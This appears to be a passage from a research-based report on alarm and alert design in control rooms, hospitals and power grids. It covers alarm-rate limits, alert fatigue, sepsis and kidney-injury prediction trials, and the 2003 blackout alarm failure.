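People can also be misled when a system gives no warning. *MDEF-AI* (2026) proposes the term "AI omission trust" for clinicians' tendency to take the absence of an AI alert as evidence that a patient is safe. No experiment supports this theory, but a test of weather advice shows how such reassurance can arise. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) examined a language model's answers about places where an official US weather alert was in force. Without access to the alerts, the model described calm conditions or no immediate threat in 26 of 69 cases, though it never denied that an alert existed. With access, it never described conditions that way. The model was answering questions, but an agent that writes routine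 status summaries for a control room could reassure its readers in the same way.

### How many alarms can one person handle?

Even correct warnings compete for attention, so industry guidance limits the total. The best-known limits come from a British trade association, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), which first published them in 1999. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of that guide, Publication 191. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, reproduce the original scale for one operator, with the two "possibly" grades added by their own study team:

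| Alarms in 10 minutes | Steady operation | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1–2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2–5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5–10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10–20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20–100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
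| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

ISA-18.2 gives similar values of one or two alarms per 10 minutes in steady operation and fewer than 10 in any 10 minutes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both documents to define an "alarm flood", which begins at more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends when the rate drops below 5.

Support for the limit of 10 came after EEMUA published it. Researchers filmed operators during simulated upsets and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds to handle. Earlier workload research suggested that people should be busy no more than 80 per cent of the time. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives about 61 seconds per alarm, or roughly 10 alarms in 10 minutes.

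Later tests suggest that skilled people can handle more for a while. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two simulator studies at Louisiana State University. Students responded equally fast at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms per 10 minutes and more slowly at 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour at each of several higher rates. At 30 per 10 minutes, an alarm arrived every 20 seconds but each took them almost 26 seconds, so a queue built up and low-priority alarms waited. The operators had nothing else to do in these tests, whereas in a real control room they also have to deal with telephones, paperwork and colleagues. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) recommends no more than one alarm a minute, which is close to EEMUA's limit for upsets.

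Many control rooms exceed these limits. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants, and found an average of 2.3 alarms per 10 minutes. About a third averaged less than one, but 24 of the 37 had at least one 10-minute period with more than 100. Actual rates were probably higher, because the companies had more data for their better consoles. The equipment supplier ABB, in *The key to operator effectiveness*, gives an average of 2,000 alarms a day in power plants, or about 14 every 10 minutes. A supplier's executive writing in Smart Water Magazine puts the average for British water utilities at 40,000 to 60,000 alarms a quarter, or about 440 to 660 a day, but doesn't say how many operators share them.

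Intensive care has comparable numbers. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports averages of 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day in four German units, mostly because a vital sign crossed a fixed limit. A nurse with two beds would get about two alarms every 10 minutes on average. Only 11 to 16 of each bed's daily alarms were in the most urgent category.

Most of these alarms need no action, though many are accurate. For example, a patient's oxygen level may really drop below the limit but recover within seconds. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 71 per cent of alarms were valid and 15 per cent were false. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites studies in which fewer than 23 per cent needed an intervention. A more accurate sensor would remove the false alarms, but most of the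 alarms that need no action would remain.

Operators may ignore alarms even when they arrive at a tolerable rate. According to a briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, operators at the Longford gas plant in Australia received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. That is two or three per 10 minutes, about average for a refinery console. During one incident they received 8,500 alarms.

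### Overridden alerts

Hospitals can also measure how doctors respond to alerts, because prescribing software records whether each one is accepted or overridden. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that interact. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49 to 96 per cent for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87 per cent. It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant.

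Overriding an alert can be reasonable, though. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, look at the patient's chart or talk to the patient, all reasonable responses to one high reading. The software did not show whether they followed through.

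*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of them. They overrode 60 per cent of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4 per cent when the patient had not. Past use doesn't prove that a drug is safe for someone, but such a large difference suggests that doctors weren't just dismissing alerts out of habit. Override rates also ranged from 4 per cent in emergency care to 57 per cent in rheumatology, so a single hospital-wide rate is a poor measure of alert fatigue.

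Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines before the pharmacist has finished a necessary earlier step. A high override rate is a good reason to inspect an alert, but someone has to review the case to judge whether an override was wrong.

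*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that repeated false positives can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians dismiss true alerts as well. A survey of British nurses, described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, found more overrides and a greater self-reported loss of vigilance among those who received over 20 alerts a shift than among those who received fewer than 10. Busier wards may produce both more alerts and less attention, so the survey doesn't establish that the extra alerts caused these differences.

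### When false alarms do little harm

The main evidence that people can tolerate many false alarms comes from public weather warnings. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people said they took protective action. Residents overestimated how accurate the warnings were.

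*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), however, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Casualty counts are stronger evidence than people's accounts of what they do, although the areas could differ in other ways that affect casualties. Whichever result is right, a household that hears a few tornado warnings a year is in a very different position from a nurse who hears 250 alarms a day.

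Driving experiments also disagree. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored the warning sounds once the researchers added false alarms, whether or not the sounds were mostly reliable. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) summarises research finding that a false alarm usually reduces trust less than a miss does, perhaps because the miss does more damage.

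Some people report no fatigue because they have already given up on the warnings, and a staff survey would record their answers as a good result. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the hospital's alerts were ineffective, so staff did not rely on them and "there's no fatigue involved".

The loss from a false alarm seems to depend on how often people are interrupted, whether they can check the alarm, and what else they have to do. None of this evidence supports a fixed penalty per false alarm, like the waterworks' one percentage point. An operator would do better to measure its own staff's response times to real and test alarms than to use a laboratory figure.

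### Ways to reduce alarms, and what they can hide

The safest first step is to fix the few alarms that cause most of the noise, because repairing a faulty sensor or correcting a badly chosen limit does not hide real problems. HPOG's note describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85 per cent of the activity and one went off 921 times in a week. Sherif and Hall describe a wastewater plant in Ottawa that had over 250 alarms permanently on. Within three months, staff cut these to fewer than 50 and halved the average alarm frequency.

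Removing an alarm because nobody acts on it is risky. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues' *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* argues against heavy pruning because operators use "unnecessary" alarms to follow what the plant is doing. They cite a study in which a new display cut alarms by 80 per cent, yet operators took more control actions and needed longer to stabilise the situation. The display also introduced colour coding, so the cut may not have been the cause. In their own experiment, 45 people picked out target alarms from a stream of messages. Slowing the stream from one message a second to one every four seconds helped, but raising the share of targets from 2 to 10 per cent made no detectable difference. With only five people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A plant can move alarms that nobody acts on to a log or status display, which keeps the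 information available without interrupting operators.

Delays and "deadbands" deal with readings that hover around a limit. A delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed beyond the limit for, say, 10 seconds. A deadband keeps the alarm on until the reading has moved well back inside the limit, so it does not sound again at each small crossing. Delays suit the brief oxygen drops of intensive care, but they leave less time to respond. They can also hide a worsening fault. If a pressure keeps crossing its limit for 8 seconds at a time, an alarm with a 10-second delay never sounds.

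Grouping software lists related alarms under their probable cause. When a power line is disconnected, a low-voltage alarm on it is a consequence, so the operator loses nothing if the software hides it. But *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) points out that the same alarm can be the main sign of a fault in other circumstances. Software that misjudges the context will hide the new fault's alarm under the old fault. This is most likely during a large disturbance, when several things fail at once.

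Operators can also suppress an alarm by hand, usually during maintenance or unusual operation. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, reports that an operator bypassed an alarm and forgot the bypass until they noticed something was wrong. Staff there kept personal lists of the alarms they had bypassed. A bypass that expires automatically and appears on the next shift's screen removes most of this risk.

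AI ranking could reduce false alarms the most. Suppose a program ranks the earlier detector's 575 warnings and shows staff only the top fifth, which includes 95 per cent of the real ones. Staff then see 115 warnings, of which 76 are right. If they respond to 66 per cent of warnings, the same share as are right, they answer about 50 real events instead of 11. They don't see the other 460 warnings, including 4 about real dangers, and they will be less inclined to look for those dangers once they have learned to trust the shorter list.

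Some programs learn which alerts to suppress from clinicians' past responses. If tired staff have been dismissing an important alert, the program learns to hide it, so staff can no longer respond to it. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds only single-site studies that support learned suppression. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* comes from a project that uses AI differently, to suggest alarm limits for each patient. A limit based on a patient's own recent readings would prevent many nuisance alarms, but it could also adjust to a slow decline without triggering an alarm.

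Someone therefore has to check the warnings the program hides. Reviewing a random tenth of the 460 hidden warnings would find a real danger less than half the time, so a small sample can make a bad filter look safe. It is more efficient for staff to search the hidden warnings after each real incident for one that should have reached them.

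## What happened when hospital software began to warn staff unasked?

Many of the predictive warnings that hospitals have tried are for sepsis, which is common, often fatal and easier to treat early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality. If software could recognise sepsis hours before a doctor, a hospital might reasonably accept many false alarms.

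### The first Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its statistical sepsis model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis (*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, 2021). The model alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

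The model caught 843 sepsis cases, or 33 per cent, and about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case. Sepsis occurred in 5.4 per cent of hospitalisations without an alert, compared with 6.6 per cent of all hospitalisations, so the absence of an alert gave nurses almost no grounds for reassurance.

The alerts also came late. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments during 2023. The median lead time was zero minutes, and the 80 per cent interval ran from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to nearly 7 hours after. About 31 per cent of the visits with an alert involved sepsis at some point. The share was 7.6 per cent when the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window.

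One reason for the delay is that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. When a doctor who suspects an infection orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises, and an alert then advises the doctor to consider sepsis. A validation study may count this as a correct warning, although the doctor learns nothing new from it.

Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy depended on such cases. They used the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. According to Dutta and colleagues, the model's AUROC was 0.62 over the whole hospital stay but 0.47, no better than chance, when Kamran's team counted only predictions made before treatment began.

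In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using its original model and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the newer one.

### Measuring lead time against the clinician

Most studies measure lead time up to the moment when a patient's record first meets a formal definition of sepsis. The widely used Sepsis-3 definition requires signs of infection together with failing organs. A stricter test uses the time when clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis, which researchers can estimate from the earliest order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis):

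clinical lead time = time of first sepsis-related order − time of alert

Even this measure overstates how much warning staff get if it counts from when the score crosses the threshold but nobody opens the patient's record until 40 minutes later.

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, which is also statistical but can be retrained by hospitals on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and measured lead time both ways. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold at the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The last row of the table combines this 60 per cent figure with the cases they excluded.

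| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores above threshold with sepsis in the next 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Median lead before formal sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Median lead before clinician's first order, hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
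| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases with a warning | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new model is a clear improvement on the original. At the same sensitivity, only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients the original model flagged at these sites had sepsis. The new model also usually warned clinicians before they placed their first order, early enough for them to act on the warning.

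However, the lead times cover only the cases that the model caught. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour of care unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. When these patients and the missed cases are included, more than half of the sepsis patients at Michigan and MetroHealth got no warning, so the median lead time was zero. A hospital could lower the threshold to catch more cases, but it would also get more false alarms.

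The second and third rows differ so much because they measure different things. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains that many studies judge a model once per patient, for example by the highest score of the stay. A high score on Monday then counts as a correct warning of sepsis on Thursday. But a nurse deciding whether to fetch a doctor needs to know about the next few hours, and for that purpose at least 95 per cent of the scores above the threshold were wrong. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

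Their figures may also overstate the model's accuracy, because clinicians could see its alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count as evidence of infection under Sepsis-3. The alert could then be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier level at all four sites, which suggests that this effect was small.

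Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and hiding its scores from clinicians. They compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis. At a threshold of 9, the model would have flagged 21 per cent of all patients. It would have caught 82 per cent of Sepsis-3 cases with a median lead of 3.4 hours, and 11 per cent of its warnings would have been right. Under the definition that the US government uses to monitor sepsis rates, the same scores gave a lead of 1.4 hours, and only 6 per cent of warnings were right. Hospitals therefore need to know which definition a supplier used to interpret the lead time it quotes.

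The silent test also checked whether the new model still relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Its accuracy held up when the researchers discarded predictions made after an order for cultures or antibiotics, but its AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order. That is still far better than the first model's performance, but part of the new model's apparent accuracy seems to come from patients whom staff had already begun to investigate.

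Neither the formal definition nor the first order shows when treatment should have started. The title of a 2025 survey of 153 clinicians states the problem: *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*. A model can predict the Sepsis-3 time very accurately and still warn at the wrong moment.

A model's accuracy also depends on where it is used. In the silent test, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill, so the model has less to distinguish patients by. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* covers more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals and reports that the first model's performance also varied between them.

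### Results before and after the alerts

Accurate scores do not by themselves help patients, so some hospitals have compared outcomes before and after switching on the alerts. In 2026 *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reported good results for Epic's model at one health system. The researchers used 86,884 earlier encounters to predict what would have happened to 14,254 later patients without the model. They expected 1.82 per cent to die in hospital, and 1.21 per cent did. There were also fewer long stays and less antibiotic use than expected.

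The sepsis alert may have prevented some deaths, but it probably didn't cut all hospital deaths by a third. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for 46 per cent of hospital deaths. If the share was similar here, the alert must have prevented more than 70 per cent of sepsis deaths to produce such a fall, unless it also saved patients with other conditions. The later period covered only four months, from late August to December, while the earlier one lasted almost fifteen. The expected figures are sound only if the prediction accounts for every other change in the patients and their care.

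The results in children are more modest and easier to believe. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments where a statistical model's alert interrupted the nurse and triggered a "huddle", a short team meeting about the child. Average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result, and children received their first dose of intravenous fluid about 17 minutes sooner.

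Before the change, 45 of 741 children with sepsis (6.1 per cent) died within 30 days, compared with 52 of 1,114 (4.7 per cent) afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. Staff also diagnosed sepsis in a larger share of visits after the change. If the additional cases were milder, they would lower the death rate even if the alert saved nobody. The model was less accurate in practice than its vendor had reported.

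COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis, has stronger results. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two University of California San Diego emergency departments. After the alert was introduced, sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative fall of 17 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 3.5 points, so the true effect could be very small. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments 5 percentage points more often, which makes a real effect more plausible.

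Even so, changes in patients, staffing or sepsis training could account for some of the improvement. The comparison period began in January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the period with the alert lasted only about five months. The statistical adjustment could correct only for differences the researchers had measured.

### TREWS and the problem of prompt responders

The best-known favourable result comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a statistical model that Johns Hopkins hospitals use. TREWS flags possible sepsis for a clinician to confirm or dismiss. At one 285-bed community hospital, it replaced a pop-up that followed a fixed rule, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the main study monitored more than 590,000 patient encounters.

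The study compared patients whose TREWS alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts waited longer. It did not compare patients with and without TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the results for 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative difference of 18.7 per cent. These figures imply mortality of about 14.3 per cent with prompt confirmation and 17.6 per cent without it. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* credits the system with getting antibiotics to patients 1.85 hours sooner.

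Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and that choice can produce a difference in mortality between patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly and the rest, even if the alert has no effect. The table shows a made-up example with 1,000 patients. Half have typical sepsis, and 10 per cent of them die. The other half have sepsis complicated by other illnesses, and 25 per cent of them die. Clinicians recognise the typical cases more easily, so they promptly confirm 80 per cent of those alerts but only 40 per cent of the others.

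| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typical cases | 400 | 100 |
| Complicated cases | 200 | 300 |
| Deaths | 90 | 85 |
| Mortality | 15% | 21% |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut mortality by 6 percentage points, although in this example it saves nobody. Researchers can adjust for the other illnesses if the record contains them, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looks unwell, or for a ward so busy that staff were slow both to respond to the alert and to treat the patient. A patient who dies an hour after the alert, before anyone responds to it, also counts among the late confirmations.

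Even perfect adjustment could not show how quickly clinicians would have found the sepsis without TREWS, though it could show that they should respond promptly once an alert has appeared. Finding out how they would have done without it requires withholding the alert from comparable patients.

### A randomised trial of kidney alerts

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, did withhold the alert. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often causes no symptoms. It occurs in roughly 15 per cent of hospital patients, and doctors record it in fewer than half of these cases. The alert used fixed limits. It was triggered when creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove, rose by 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week.

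The trial took place at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When a clinician opened the record of an eligible patient, the software randomly assigned that patient to alerts or to usual care. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever anyone authorized to order treatment opened the record. A clinician who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis saw no more pop-ups about that patient for 48 hours. The system generated 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, or about 38 each, but clinicians never saw those for the usual-care group.

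The alerts changed clinicians' behaviour only slightly. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4 per cent of the alert group and 34.8 per cent of the usual-care group, and they recorded the kidney injury more often in the alert group. Patients in the alert group did no better, as 21.3 per cent of them had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury within 14 days, compared with 20.9 per cent of the usual-care group.

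The same clinicians often treated both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts to look for kidney injury in everyone. That would hide some of the alerts' benefit, but an effect large enough to justify 38 pop-ups per patient would probably still have been visible.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with alerts (15.6 per cent) died, compared with 33 (8.6 per cent) of those without. The relative risk of death was 1.82 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals it was 0.89, with a confidence interval that included 1, the value for no effect.

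There are some good reasons to take this seriously. Patients were assigned to groups at random, and the researchers had planned to test for differences between hospitals before the alerts began at either of these two hospitals. The gap between teaching and non-teaching hospitals was hard to attribute to chance, with a P value of 0.001 for deaths (the probability of a gap at least that large if the alerts had the same effect in both).

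But the researchers chose the division into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into a pair and a group of four in 15 ways, so a striking split is easier to find than its P value would indicate. The planned test, which compared all six hospitals, gave a much weaker P value of 0.05. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the finding is based on only 92 deaths.

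It is also unclear how the pop-up could have caused the deaths, since the changes in care that the researchers measured did not seem to explain them. If the pop-up caused the whole difference in deaths, it killed about one in every 14 patients it was used for, which is hard to reconcile with such small changes in treatment. The most reasonable reading is that the trial gave reason to suspect harm but did not establish it. Still, the trial undermines the assumption that a pop-up is at worst a nuisance. It had gone ahead without patients' consent partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare.

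Other studies of kidney alerts show that results depend heavily on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better outcomes. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable and sometimes suggested harm. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* and found no reduction in deaths. Kidney injury progressed less often with alerts, but more patients had dialysis. The sepsis results from before-and-after comparisons also call for caution, because those comparisons were not randomised.

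### CONCERN and other recent trials

The most favourable randomised evidence for a predictive model comes from a trial of CONCERN, short for "Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses". Nurses often check a patient more frequently when something seems wrong, before any vital sign crosses a limit. The model detects that pattern in nursing records and produces an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Clinicians see the score as green, yellow or red, according to Liu, who reviewed the trial.

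The year-long trial assigned whole hospital units, rather than individual patients, to CONCERN or usual care. It covered 74 units in two health systems and 60,893 encounters. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a 35.6 per cent lower risk of death and an 11.2 per cent shorter stay. The trial team has since corrected the reduction in length of stay to about 4 per cent (a ratio of 0.96), according to *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

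Unanticipated transfers to intensive care increased, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists them among the outcomes that the system should reduce. More transfers can mean that staff recognised dangerous decline sooner, and the lower death rate fits that explanation, but the explanation came after the result. A one-third reduction in deaths is also a very large effect for a coloured display, and another trial should reproduce it before hospitals count on it.

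CONCERN is a borderline case of an unsolicited warning because it shows people an assessment they did not request but does not interrupt them. The nurse whose worry it detects already knows about that worry, but the doctor may not, and the assessment can give the doctor several hours' notice. The clinical lead time therefore depends on who receives the warning.

*Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler system, a fixed-rule alert based on breathing, blood pressure and consciousness, among about 60,000 patients in Saudi Arabia. Wards switched the alert on in random order until all of them had it. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 per cent lower with the alert. Because the periods with the alert came later on every ward, this result depends partly on how well the analysis separates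 the alert's effect from other changes over time.

Trials of machine-learning sepsis alerts have shown faster treatment more often than better survival. In a Thai trial summarised in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent of those given standard care.

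Randomisation can also fail. The CoMET trial tested a display of AI risk estimates by switching it on at some beds and off at others. Clinicians tended to move the patients who seemed sickest to the beds with the display, evidently because they thought it was useful. Yin and colleagues therefore consider the trial's results at high risk of bias.

Yin and colleagues pooled six trials on deaths outside intensive care, leaving CONCERN out because it included intensive-care units. An odds ratio below 1 favours the warning system:

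| Type of system | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed rules applied to patient records | 0.91 | 0.35–2.30 |
| Predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61–2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 | 0.36–1.29 |

All three intervals are wide enough to include both a large benefit and serious harm. Adding the Saudi trial narrows the interval for fixed rules to 0.53–1.41. It is still wide because the calculation allows for real differences between hospitals and systems, so a good result in one hospital is only weak evidence that another will get the same.

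### Which alerts helped

The type of algorithm does not explain the pattern. One fixed rule was associated with fewer deaths in Saudi Arabia, while another had no measurable effect in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Results for predictive models are equally mixed.

A better explanation is that alerts helped when they led the recipient to do something useful that they were not already doing. Sepsis has treatments that work better when started early. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a pop-up naming the condition left doctors to work out what to change. In a later randomised trial with more than 5,000 participants, doctors received alerts only when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could make it worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that doctors stopped significantly more of these drugs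 and that outcomes improved in one subgroup. The subgroup result needs the same caution as the finding on deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, but the change in prescribing was the direct effect the alerts were meant to have.

Several of the more successful systems also gave someone the job of responding. The children's hospitals held a huddle, and in an American trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, a sepsis alert went to a pharmacist as well as the doctor. Other hospitals have sent alerts straight to a response team. This makes it hard to tell how much the software contributed, since a huddle or a pharmacist might speed up treatment even with a much cruder alert.

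The right alert threshold also varies between hospitals. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could flood its staff with alerts or miss most cases. Epic told the journalist Vaidya that it advises customers to validate and customise its models locally. A silent run like the one at Mass General Brigham lets a hospital do this before alerts interrupt staff. The hospital can count the alerts each shift would receive and check how many would have come before the first order.

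A silent run, in which staff don't see the alerts, cannot show whether they will respond or whether patients will benefit. Yin and colleagues found no trial that directly compared fixed rules, predictive models and continuous monitoring, and they recommend testing the whole system, from the data to the bedside response. A hospital group could do this by giving every ward the same alert and randomly choosing which wards also have a named person to answer it.

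## When should software interrupt a power-grid operator?

The evidence on power grids comes mainly from accident investigations and simulations. Hospital researchers can withhold an alert for half their patients and compare the results, but nobody can sensibly run that kind of experiment with blackouts. The best-known investigation concerns a case in which alarms stopped working.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Ontario that were home to about 50 million people, and some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had lost its control-room alarms almost two hours before without noticing. The alarms ran on conventional software that reported when a switch changed state or a measurement crossed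 a fixed limit.

At 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event, and no more alarms reached the operators' screens or the log. The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid measurements, so an operator who searched the right displays could have seen the trouble developing. The operators had no reason to search, because they took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was normal.

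| Time | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Nobody |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | AEP, a neighbouring utility, which phones FirstEnergy at 14:32 |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | FirstEnergy's IT staff, through automatic pages |
| 15:05 | A second major line fails | Neither FirstEnergy's operators nor the regional coordinator |
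| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | Nobody; IT staff believe they have fixed the fault |
| 15:32 | A third line fails | A tree-trimming crew working nearby |
| 15:41 | The first line fails for good | AEP, which phones again |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working | Operators and IT staff |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line fails and the blackout begins to spread | |

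The computers sent unsolicited pages about their own failure, but only to IT staff, who repaired the servers without telling the control room. After the restart at 15:08, the IT staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

### Why operators dismissed the phone calls

FirstEnergy's operators also received phone calls from AEP, a nuclear plant, the regional coordinator and FirstEnergy's own field staff, all with information that should have worried them. When AEP reported the 14:27 disconnection, the operator had no alarm to match it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant.

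That inference was reasonable, but it rested on the false assumption that the alarms were working. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator would normally believe such a call 90 per cent of the time, and that a working alarm system misses only 1 per cent of line failures. If the operator is certain that the system works, the missing alarm lowers the probability that the caller is right to about 8 per cent. If the operator allows a 5 per cent chance that the alarms are dead, the probability is about 35 per cent, easily high enough to justify checking the line's readings. An unnoticed alarm failure can therefore lead operators to doubt correct warnings from elsewhere.

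The regional coordinator's alarms worked and registered the switches that opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but staff had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed the alarms. In the warning chain, FirstEnergy's alarms failed at delivery, while the coordinator's failed at notice and understanding.

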